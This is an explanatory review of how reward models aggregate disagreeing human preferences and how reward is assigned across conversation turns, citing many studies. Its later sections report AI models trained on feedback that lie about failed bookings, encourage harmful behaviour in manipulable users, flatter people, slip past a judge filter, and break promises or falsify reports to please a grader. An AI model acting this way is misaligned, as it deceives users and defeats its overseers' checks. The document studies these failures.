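A 60/40 vote for advice over questions gives a reward gap of 0.41 whatever its cause. The assistant's choice of reply can matter a great deal if 60% of raters always want advice and 40% always want questions, but it hardly matters if every rater is unsure.

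Suppose we could measure how much each reply helps, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Advice | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the 60% who mildly prefer advice | 6 | 5 |
| Benefit to the 40% who strongly prefer questions | 2 | 7 |
| Average benefit | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |

The reward model gives advice higher scores than questions, although questions help people more on average. Each vote records which reply a person prefers but not by how much.

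*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a chatbot helps students, mostly from wealthy families, apply to college. The wealthy students vote against replies about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users but can badly hurt the students who need the money.

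Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Their proof uses two populations of raters. In the first, half gain 3 points from questions rather than advice and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In the second, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations vote 50/50, so collecting more votes wouldn't distinguish them.

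Ratings could do better, because a model fitted to people's scores by least squares learns the average score. But a score is only a rough measure of benefit, and people use scales differently. Averaging also gives strong preferences more weight, which some would reject. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

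Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood, or understanding of the question. They prove that a standard reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against the others.

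The proof uses the same slope as before. If raters compare every pair equally often, each reply's average predicted vote share equals its actual average share when the loss is lowest. Raising a reply's reward raises its predicted share, so the reply with the higher actual share must have the higher reward.

Their worked example has three abstract options, which could describe three replies to someone who asks whether to leave a job.

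| Reply | Benefit | Average benefit | Average vote share | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| Pros and cons | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| Platitude | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

The recommendation beats each of the others by 60 to 40 and has by far the highest average benefit. But the list of pros and cons beats the platitude by 90 to 10, so its average vote share is higher than the recommendation's, and the reward model ranks the list first.

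Without the platitude, the recommendation would have won, so the order of two replies can depend on what else raters compared them with. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that near-copies of a reply can change the winner. The paper also says that the Borda count tends to favour replies most people find acceptable over ones a majority feels strongly about, and suggests this as one reason assistants can seem bland.

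Raters can also exploit the rule. If some of the raters who want a recommendation (just over 10% of all raters) pretended to prefer the platitude to the list, the recommendation would come first.

The theorem describes a tendency to watch for, but not every reward model will show it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the theorem assumes the reward function can take any form, whereas a real reward model has to use one set of parameters for every prompt. If there are only two replies to compare, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a proof that the standard method respects pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each comparison.

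### What reward models do with contested pairs

A reward model that learned vote shares perfectly would give the two replies in a contested pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences* study, which traced many disagreements to length, format and ambiguous prompts, tested whether real models do this. It classed a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in a second dataset, HelpSteer2, were contested.

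Researchers trained several reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs of replies from each dataset. One model, trained on average helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two replies when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite replies, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for ties.

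Zhang and colleagues then tried to identify contested pairs by the size of the gap. A useful method would usually give a contested pair a smaller gap than one that people agreed on. On MultiPref, a standard model trained on majority labels did so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual vote lowered the figure to 44%.

That last result is surprising because, under the formula, training on individual votes should shrink the gaps on contested pairs. It did shrink gaps in general, but not contested pairs' gaps in particular. The models evidently hadn't learned to recognise from the text which replies would divide people. One possible reason for the below-chance result is that contested pairs often differ visibly in length or style, and a model that has learned to reward such features will predict a large gap.

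Judge models had the same fault. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). This matters for training whenever a judge supplies the feedback, especially if it scores a whole style of reply lower. On ambiguous prompts, replies covering several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies asking for clarification averaged 6.94. A judge like this would probably mark down an adviser who asks questions first.

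Forcing people to choose between replies can also hide that they would accept either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three replies to a prompt about a locally contested matter was acceptable. Three participants judged the replies to each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three accepted more than one reply.

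However, participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The 79% therefore shows that participants were willing to accept several replies, but it doesn't show that particular losing replies had firm support. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, and a trained one would still give a positive reward to a close runner-up. Training removes the runner-up only when it optimises strongly for the highest score.

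### Predicting a spread as well as an average

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to predict a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the probability of preferring A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z*. A reply that some people love and others hate should get a large *s*. In another version, the model spreads its prediction over ten possible scores.

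They tested both on conversations with two candidate final replies. Half of the labels indicated the more helpful reply and half the more harmless one, but the reward model had no information about which criterion each label used. The researchers then used 187 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from chatbots to check how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply on harmless prompts |
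|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row ranks each reply by a score near the bottom of its predicted range. This roughly halved the standard model's preference for harmful replies and slightly reduced helpfulness. The benefit came from being cautious about replies on which the two kinds of label conflicted. Predicting a range did not help by itself, since ranking by its average made the problem worse.

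Zhang and colleagues extended the method to use ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. On MultiPref, when given one contested pair of replies and one agreed pair, their model identified the contested pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model. It predicted which reply people chose just as well as the standard model did. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 identified the contested pair 64.8% of the time. That is accurate enough to select pairs for a second look, but more than a third of such comparisons would still be wrong.

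Votes alone also can't determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 leaves all predicted votes unchanged. For example, a 60/40 vote fits a gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Because people only compare replies to the same prompt, the multiplier could differ between prompts, so votes can't show whether two replies are nearly equal or very different but divisive.

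The ratings of slight and strong preference help because they put a scale on the gaps. Fang and colleagues instead ask two extra questions about each reply: is its quality above a low threshold τ₁, and is it above a high threshold τ₂? If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the points on the bell curve that match the two shares of "yes", then

*s* = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and μ = τ₁ + *s* *z*₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of people put a reply above 0 and 16% put it above 2, then *z*₁ is 1, *z*₂ is −1, and the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the shares for another reply are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2, so it is equally good on average but more divisive.

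Fang and colleagues' model, trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset with one set of these extra labels, chose the right reply in 83.8% of cases on one benchmark. A standard model scored 79.4%, and a model that predicted a mean and variance without the extra labels scored 78.7%. On a second benchmark, the new model had a small lead (61.4% against 60.9%), but it scored slightly below the standard model on that benchmark when both were trained on MultiPref.

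The extra labels came from another reward model or from a strong judge model, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. A single judge also can't show how much people differ. If it scores a reply just above the low threshold, the answer is "yes", not "69% of people say yes". To measure that disagreement, researchers would need several people to answer both questions about each reply, which would cost more than collecting votes.

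### Rewards for groups and individuals

A developer who knows which raters share a standard can train a separate reward model for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) began by measuring how well a single model predicts a minority's choices, using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, which is worse than chance for the minority.

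The method finds the groups of raters automatically. It starts with two reward models and assigns each rater to the one that better predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the raters assigned to it and repeats both steps. After four rounds, it had sorted all the simulated raters correctly. Real raters may not fall into such neat groups, and the method requires data showing which votes came from the same person.

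At each stage of training, the method then finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise it. In one test, GPT-4 judged replies on behalf of two groups. It preferred the resulting model's replies to the starting model's 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60.0% for the second. With a single reward, the figures were 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were of equal size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group was ten times larger. The comparison with equal groups is fairer because the new method also learned from equal groups. The test had only 50 questions, so the differences are rough estimates.

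Votes also can't show which group is worst off, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves its votes unchanged. A reward of 2 for one group could therefore be better or worse than a reward of 3 for another. Someone has to put the groups on a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide which group gets protection. In a related experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short, positive review could satisfy both. It's harder for one reply to satisfy both people who want a recommendation and people who want it withheld.

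Personal rewards avoid the compromise. In variational preference learning, the reward depends on the reply and on a description of the person, which the model infers from a few of their choices. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that training this earlier method requires a record of who cast each vote, and that the model sometimes learns to ignore the description.

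Kalra and colleagues' alternative works with anonymous votes. It represents each option as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected option's numbers from the chosen option's, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict their answers. It worked in simulated tasks such as driving and moving a robot arm, but nobody has shown that it works for advice.

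Each new user has to answer questions before they benefit, and one set of answers may not cover every situation. Someone might want the AI to recommend a choice about a job but only ask questions about a marriage. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found such distinctions in 1,500 open-ended answers from the PRISM survey, where people often separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. Almost half asked for truthfulness, but some meant sourced claims, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included.

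A reward model trained on one person's preferences can also learn to reward flattery. If it learns those preferences accurately, it will pick up the preference for agreeable replies that Cheng and colleagues found.

### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose views count. Its model predicts how each individual rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the program repeatedly fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who match. It averages each jury's predicted labels and reports the median of these averages.

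Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. On average, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times as large in their juries as in the original dataset, and the change in membership altered 14% of the verdicts. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicted one rating for everyone.

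A coaching service could give half of the jury seats to professional coaches and half to people who have used coaching. This makes the choice of raters explicit, whereas a pooled dataset gives the most weight to whoever supplied the most labels. But the service needs to know who each rater is and have enough labels from each to predict their views. It also has to defend its choice of jury, and minority members can still be outvoted.

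Another approach uses several reward models and doesn't require knowing who the raters are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a small set of models whose preferences split in similar proportions to people's. If 60% of raters prefer a response that gives advice and 40% prefer one that asks questions, three of five models might favour the advice and two the questions. The paper proves that a small set can come close to the raters' splits, and that the number of models needed depends on the error allowed rather than the number of raters. The developer still has to decide what an assistant should do when its reward models disagree.

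### Five rules and three replies

The three replies about leaving a job show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a developer somehow knew how much each person would benefit from each reply.

| What the rule favours | Chosen reply | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average vote share (standard reward model) | Pros and cons | 2.8 |
| Winning every head-to-head vote | Recommendation | 6.0 |
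| Best result for the worst-off group | Platitude | 2.0 |
| Highest score near the bottom of the range | Platitude | 2.0 |
| Each person's own favourite | Varies | 7.1 |

The cautious rule that worked well against harmful replies selects the platitude here, because it is the only reply that scores at least 2 points with everyone. Protecting the worst-off group leads to the same choice. Both rules make sense when a bad reply could cause serious harm. In career advice, where a poor reply may only waste someone's time, they would produce an inoffensive assistant that few people find useful.

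Personal rewards do best, but only if the developer can correctly identify each person's favourite. The second rule is the idea behind Nash learning, which trains a model to produce replies that no alternative beats on average in head-to-head votes. With only two replies, Nash learning follows the majority, so in the earlier 60/40 example it would choose advice and do nothing for the 40% who strongly prefer questions.

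### When one averaged reward is good enough

A single reward takes few resources to train, needs no information about raters, and uses every vote in the same model. If disagreement comes from random error, the reward ranks replies correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it also ranks them by average benefit when people's reactions vary around the average in the same way for every reply. That condition could roughly hold when replies differ slightly in clarity or tone, but it is unlikely to hold for a recommendation that some people badly want and others resent.

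The Borda count also has good properties. For example, it never ranks a reply above one that everyone prefers to it. The alternatives are less mature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the research on personal rewards, worst-off groups and Nash learning is not yet settled practice.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average benefit a single reward can lose in the worst case. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average that the trained model achieves. The distortion depends on β, which measures how reliably people's votes reflect their benefit. At β = 5, a person who gains the maximum possible benefit from one reply and nothing from the other votes for the beneficial reply 99.3% of the time.

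Some loss is unavoidable. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for some population. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average benefit. Nash learning comes close to this limit. For the standard method, the worst case is at least about β, but it stays bounded as long as training can move freely away from the starting model.

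Limiting that movement makes the standard method's worst case much worse, because distortion can then grow exponentially with β or even without bound. This is a serious objection, since developers usually do limit movement. But the worst case is for the most awkward possible population, not a typical one. Researchers also disagree about how worried to be. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply to Gölz and colleagues with a title that describes the standard method as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

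A sensible default is to train one reward model on vote shares instead of majority labels, and to move to a more elaborate method only if the same people keep dissenting across many pairs.

### From single replies to conversations

Little of this evidence comes from judgements of whole conversations. Zhang, Fang and their colleagues used choices between replies, Chua and colleagues used single replies to single prompts, and Gordon and colleagues used individual comments. Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used data that included conversations, but raters compared only the final replies.

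The mathematics applies to any two things people can compare, including conversations, but the sizes of the effects may not carry over from replies to conversations. Two conversations differ in many more ways than two replies do, so raters have more room to apply different standards. Each comparison also takes longer, which makes it expensive to collect several votes per pair or enough labels to model each rater.

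But in a conversation, unlike a single reply, the person can reveal some of the hidden context. Suppose raters split 60/40 for advice when they see only "Should I leave my job?" If the person then says they want help thinking it through, not an opinion, 95% of raters might favour questions. The reward gap would change from 0.41 in favour of advice to 2.94 in favour of questions, without a model of each rater. This only works if the reward model receives the whole conversation and its training data include cases where people explain what they want.

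An assistant can also ask what the person wants, though rewarding each reply separately may discourage this. The judge that gave clarifying questions 6.94 out of 10 scored them without seeing the better answers that might have followed. A fairer test would have people vote only after both assistants finish the conversation, and then estimate how much the question contributed to the result.

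## How should reward be spread over the turns of a conversation?

Credit assignment means working out which turns of a conversation deserve credit or blame for how it ended. Developers who train a model on conversations have to choose a way to do this, because the training algorithm requires a number for every reply. They can apply one reward from the end of the conversation to all the replies, score each reply separately, or combine the two.

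Suppose an adviser gives six replies, the fourth of which ignores what the person said about their savings, and the conversation still ends well.

| Reward | Replies 1 to 3 | Reply 4 | Replies 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward at the end | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A reward for each turn | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Half of each | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The reward at the end of the conversation makes the model more likely to ignore people's savings in future. Rewarding each turn separately discourages this mistake, but only if the scorer notices it.

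### One reward at the end

With an end reward, nobody has to define a good turn, so advisers who work in different ways can all earn it. Its main cost is noise. Suppose a fraction *e* of the success labels are wrong, in both directions equally. If a reply leads to success with probability *p*, the share of conversations labelled successful is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If each label has a probability *e* of being wrong, the gap between two replies' recorded success rates is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. For example, if one reply leads to success 70% of the time and another 60%, and 20% of labels are wrong, the recorded rates are 62% and 56%. Because the data needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, training needs about 2.8 times (1/0.6²) as many conversations as with correct labels.

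| Share of labels that are wrong | Recorded gap | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 1× |
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6× |
| 20% | 6 points | 2.8× |
| 30% | 4 points | 6.3× |
| 40% | 2 points | 25× |

The problem gets worse as conversations get longer. If ten replies contribute equally and independently to the result, each accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the final reward, even when every label is correct.

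More data helps only if errors are equally common for every kind of reply. Suppose the weaker reply helps 60% of people but flatters them, so 40% of those it fails still report success and only 10% of those it helps report failure. Its recorded success rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%, compared with 62% for the better reply. Extra conversations would make training more likely to favour the flattering reply.

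In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one language model play every participant in a conversation and rewarded each participant at the end. In Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden team tries to avoid being voted out, the winning side received a reward of 1 and the losing side 0. One side always wins, however badly everyone plays, so poor turns often received credit. Their small models tended to repeat the game's instructions or mix languages, and training easily failed without countermeasures.

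Treating a long conversation as a single string of words made the training signal too erratic. Jiang and colleagues filtered out poor turns and passed the reward back in two stages, first to the turns and then to the words within each turn. With these changes, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

### A reward for each turn

Rewarding each turn gives the model more to learn from in each conversation, but it trains the model to do whatever the turn scorer rates highly. Counting open questions and counting suggestions put the job conversation at opposite ends of the scale, and using these counts as turn rewards would train one adviser to ask questions and another to make suggestions.

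*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward at each turn with one at the end. At each turn, the model writes several alternative replies and a simulated user reacts to each one. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. Each reply's reward is its value minus the average for the alternatives, with the difference divided by their standard deviation. If four replies produce reactions of 1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The reward at the end depends on whether the user's task succeeded.

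Feng and colleagues report that the mixture improved both task success and users' sentiment, but its effect on the accuracy of the replies' content varied. Immediate reactions are probably a poorer guide in emotional support, as they were in the crisis-line conversations.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, designed a mixture for that situation. It rewards a reply for its immediate effect and for the progress that follows it:

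1. A language model plays a person in distress. Three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, describe how far the person still is from feeling understood, emotionally supported and actively helped.
2. After each reply, a judge model estimates how much the reply changed each number.
3. A program calculates the remaining distance to zero, √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²).
4. The reply's immediate reward is the reduction in that distance.
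5. The reply's return is its immediate reward plus all later rewards, with each further turn counting 5% less.

If the distance starts at 10 and is 10, 7 and 3 after the first three replies, the immediate rewards are 0, 3 and 4. The returns are

- first reply: 0 + 0.95 × 3 + 0.95² × 4 ≈ 6.5
- second reply: 3 + 0.95 × 4 = 6.8
- third reply: 4

The first reply, perhaps a question, had no visible effect but still gets credit for what followed.

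The model holds four conversations from the same starting situation. The training program compares each return with the returns at the same turn number in the other conversations, and each immediate reward with the immediate rewards from every turn of all four conversations. Both comparisons subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, and the average of the two results determines how strongly training encourages the reply at that turn. Returns need a separate comparison because they vary systematically with the turn number, while immediate rewards don't.

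This is only an approximation, because by the fifth turn the four simulated people may be in very different states, and a reply that follows an earlier blunder starts from a worse one. Comparing replies to exactly the same state would require branching the conversation at every turn, and the number of branches would grow exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four of Alibaba's open Qwen models. The table shows the models' scores on EMPA, a test in which a model has up to 45 turns to comfort a simulated person. All three training methods used the same kind of turn score.

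| Model | Before training | Turn scores added up for the conversation | Each turn's own score | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Summing the turn scores discards most of the information in them, because the reductions in distance total the starting distance minus the final one, regardless of what happened in between. Keeping the scores separate helped every model, and adding the returns helped further.

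Replacing the training judge with either of two others changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. That is reassuring, but the three judges largely agreed with each other and with the test's judge on which way each reply moved the person. An error they all share would raise the score without helping anyone. Qwen3-32B improved by only 1.7 points on each of two other tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 15.3 on EMPA, though a smaller gain isn't surprising because those tests measure different skills. No real person in distress talked to the trained models.

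The balance between the two signals also affected conversation length. Test conversations with Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 27 turns with immediate rewards alone and about 32 with returns alone. Zhang and colleagues consider longer conversations desirable in emotional support. A company that profits from engagement has a reason to agree, so it would be worth asking users whether they also prefer longer conversations.

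### Faults spread over many turns

A reward model, rather than a judge model, could score the turns, but the usual training data are poorly suited to whole conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that most of these datasets consist of single exchanges or pairs of conversations that differ only in the last reply.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a reward model scores a conversation by adding up a score *r* for each reply. If conversations A and B share their first five replies, the gap that training adjusts is

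R(A) − R(B) = *r*(A's sixth reply) − *r*(B's sixth reply)

The first five scores cancel, so training does nothing to make them accurate. Real reward models do more than add up scores and can learn, for instance, that the last reply shouldn't contradict the first. But these pairs never contrast a conversation that keeps missing the point with one that doesn't.

Assistants also seem to be limited by a similar lack of data. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) found in *TURNWISE* that openly available training data mostly consist of single exchanges. They had a judge model compare each assistant's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same request made on its own. For nine of the ten assistants, the conversation answer won less than half the time. Adding 10,000 artificial conversations to the preference data for one small model raised its win rate from 35.0% to 41.2%.

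Li and colleagues build pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. They cut an existing conversation at a random point and continue it in two branches for up to five turns, with a language model playing both the user and the assistant. In the better branch, the assistant answers the user normally. In the worse branch, it first rewrites the user's message into a related but different request, then answers that request well. The transcript keeps only the user's original message, so the answer reads as fluent but doesn't quite address what the user asked. For example, if someone asks how long their savings would last, the assistant might explain how to save more.

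The researchers trained one reward model on about 73,000 ordinary pairs and another on the same pairs plus 31,000 new ones. At each of three turns, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and a reward model picked one. A judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated the conversations guided by the second reward model better, and the gap generally grew with the number of candidates. The second reward model was also slightly more accurate on a standard test of mostly single exchanges, scoring 87.2% compared with 85.7% for the first.

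The new pairs probably helped, but Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote them and judged the results, so the reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences. The improvement could also have come from having more data, since the researchers didn't compare the new pairs with 31,000 more ordinary ones. The pairs also teach the reward model to recognize only one kind of fault. It would need different examples to recognize an adviser who answers every question but becomes a little more flattering each turn.

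### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Some replies, such as clarifying questions, pay off only later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate that delayed benefit by simulating what happens next. After each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation with the assistant several times. The reply's reward is

reward(reply) = average of *R*(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

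*R* is the score for task success plus a judge model's score for engagement, minus a penalty for the amount of text. To limit computation, the simulation covers only the next few turns, and two turns gave a good balance.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately but makes unwanted assumptions, such as deleting common words. The other asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher, but the question scores much higher in the simulation because it leads to a correct program.

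In these simulations, all the continuations start from the same point with the same user, so a reply can't score well just because the texter was easy to help, as it could in the crisis-line forecasts of pivotal moments. The estimate still depends on how realistic the simulated user is, and that user may be too cooperative.

Unlike most work on training for conversation, this study included a test with real users. In the test, 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants over at least eight turns: a small open model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the model trained by simulation. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the model instructed to ask questions, partly because it asked many unnecessary ones.

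The trained model had this fault too, though apparently less often. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

The participants graded their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would have found them better. Training also relied on a reference answer for each task, such as a published article that the finished document should resemble. A conversation about leaving a job has no such reference, so the developer would have to use a judge's opinion or a simulated client's satisfaction instead, and the scores for simulated outcomes would be much less reliable.

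### Training on approval

Users' own feedback is an attractive alternative because it is free and comes from the people the assistant serves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

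In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors but couldn't see what the tool had done. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described temptations such as drugs or violence and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training.

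Most real users wouldn't reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would. The model still learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could use background details, such as a description of someone as gullible, to tell the two groups apart. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

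Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users were sometimes unrealistic, and the harm might take longer to appear in larger models with better safety training. But the experiments show that the harm can occur even when few users are manipulable. A model that can recognise these users earns the most approval by treating them differently, and the difference is almost impossible to detect from the average rating.

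OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

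A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment, since several changes may have contributed.

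The warning signs were weak. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update. It began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

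### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn a more general strategy than flattery: working out what its grader wants and doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that serves its grader behaves the same as one that serves its users whenever the grader and users want the same thing.

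Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool they needed to finish.

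The test used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, on falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some tests. Choices changed much less across versions in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

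None of this evidence comes from coaching or emotional support, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. Coding tasks contain obvious clues about grading, such as automatic tests. A rubric for advice is less visible, but a model trained on millions of scored conversations could still learn which replies score well. It might ask open questions when it predicts that a rubric will reward them, and flatter people when it predicts that they will rate the reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

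### Safeguards

Measuring outcomes later addresses the short-sightedness that OpenAI described. Williams and colleagues also name it as one reason for bad feedback, since users may approve of a reply before its harm appears. A user whose booking failed, for example, will know by the time they reach the airport. But using later outcomes as a training reward requires many labels. If 20% of labels are wrong, telling success rates of 60% and 70% apart takes about 1,050 labels per group, compared with 356 if all are correct. Developers can collect that many to compare two versions of a chatbot, but not to judge every kind of reply, so delayed outcomes are more practical as a check on training than as its main signal.

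Rubrics can act as limits, which only withdraw the reward from a turn that breaks a rule, instead of targets, which give more reward for more of a behaviour. Jiang and colleagues used rubrics as limits by having a judge model check whether each turn sounded natural, showed some reasoning, had the right format and avoided common failures. A turn that failed the check received no reward, even if the conversation ended well. Their models therefore had no incentive to add more reasoning or polite phrases than the check required.

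Limits are weakest against faults that the judge can't detect. Williams and colleagues used a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking experiment the trained model stopped lying about success and learned to talk people out of the trip, which was harder for the judge to detect. If a filter misses 10% of harmful replies and users reward those replies, training makes them more common.

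Withheld evaluators are measures that developers use to test a model but not to train it. Jiang and colleagues tested their models on five qualities that hadn't been part of the reward, including empathy and willingness to compromise. The models improved more on these than on the qualities they were trained on, which suggests they learned more than how to score well on particular criteria. But GPT-5 models supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so a general bias in their judgement would have raised both.

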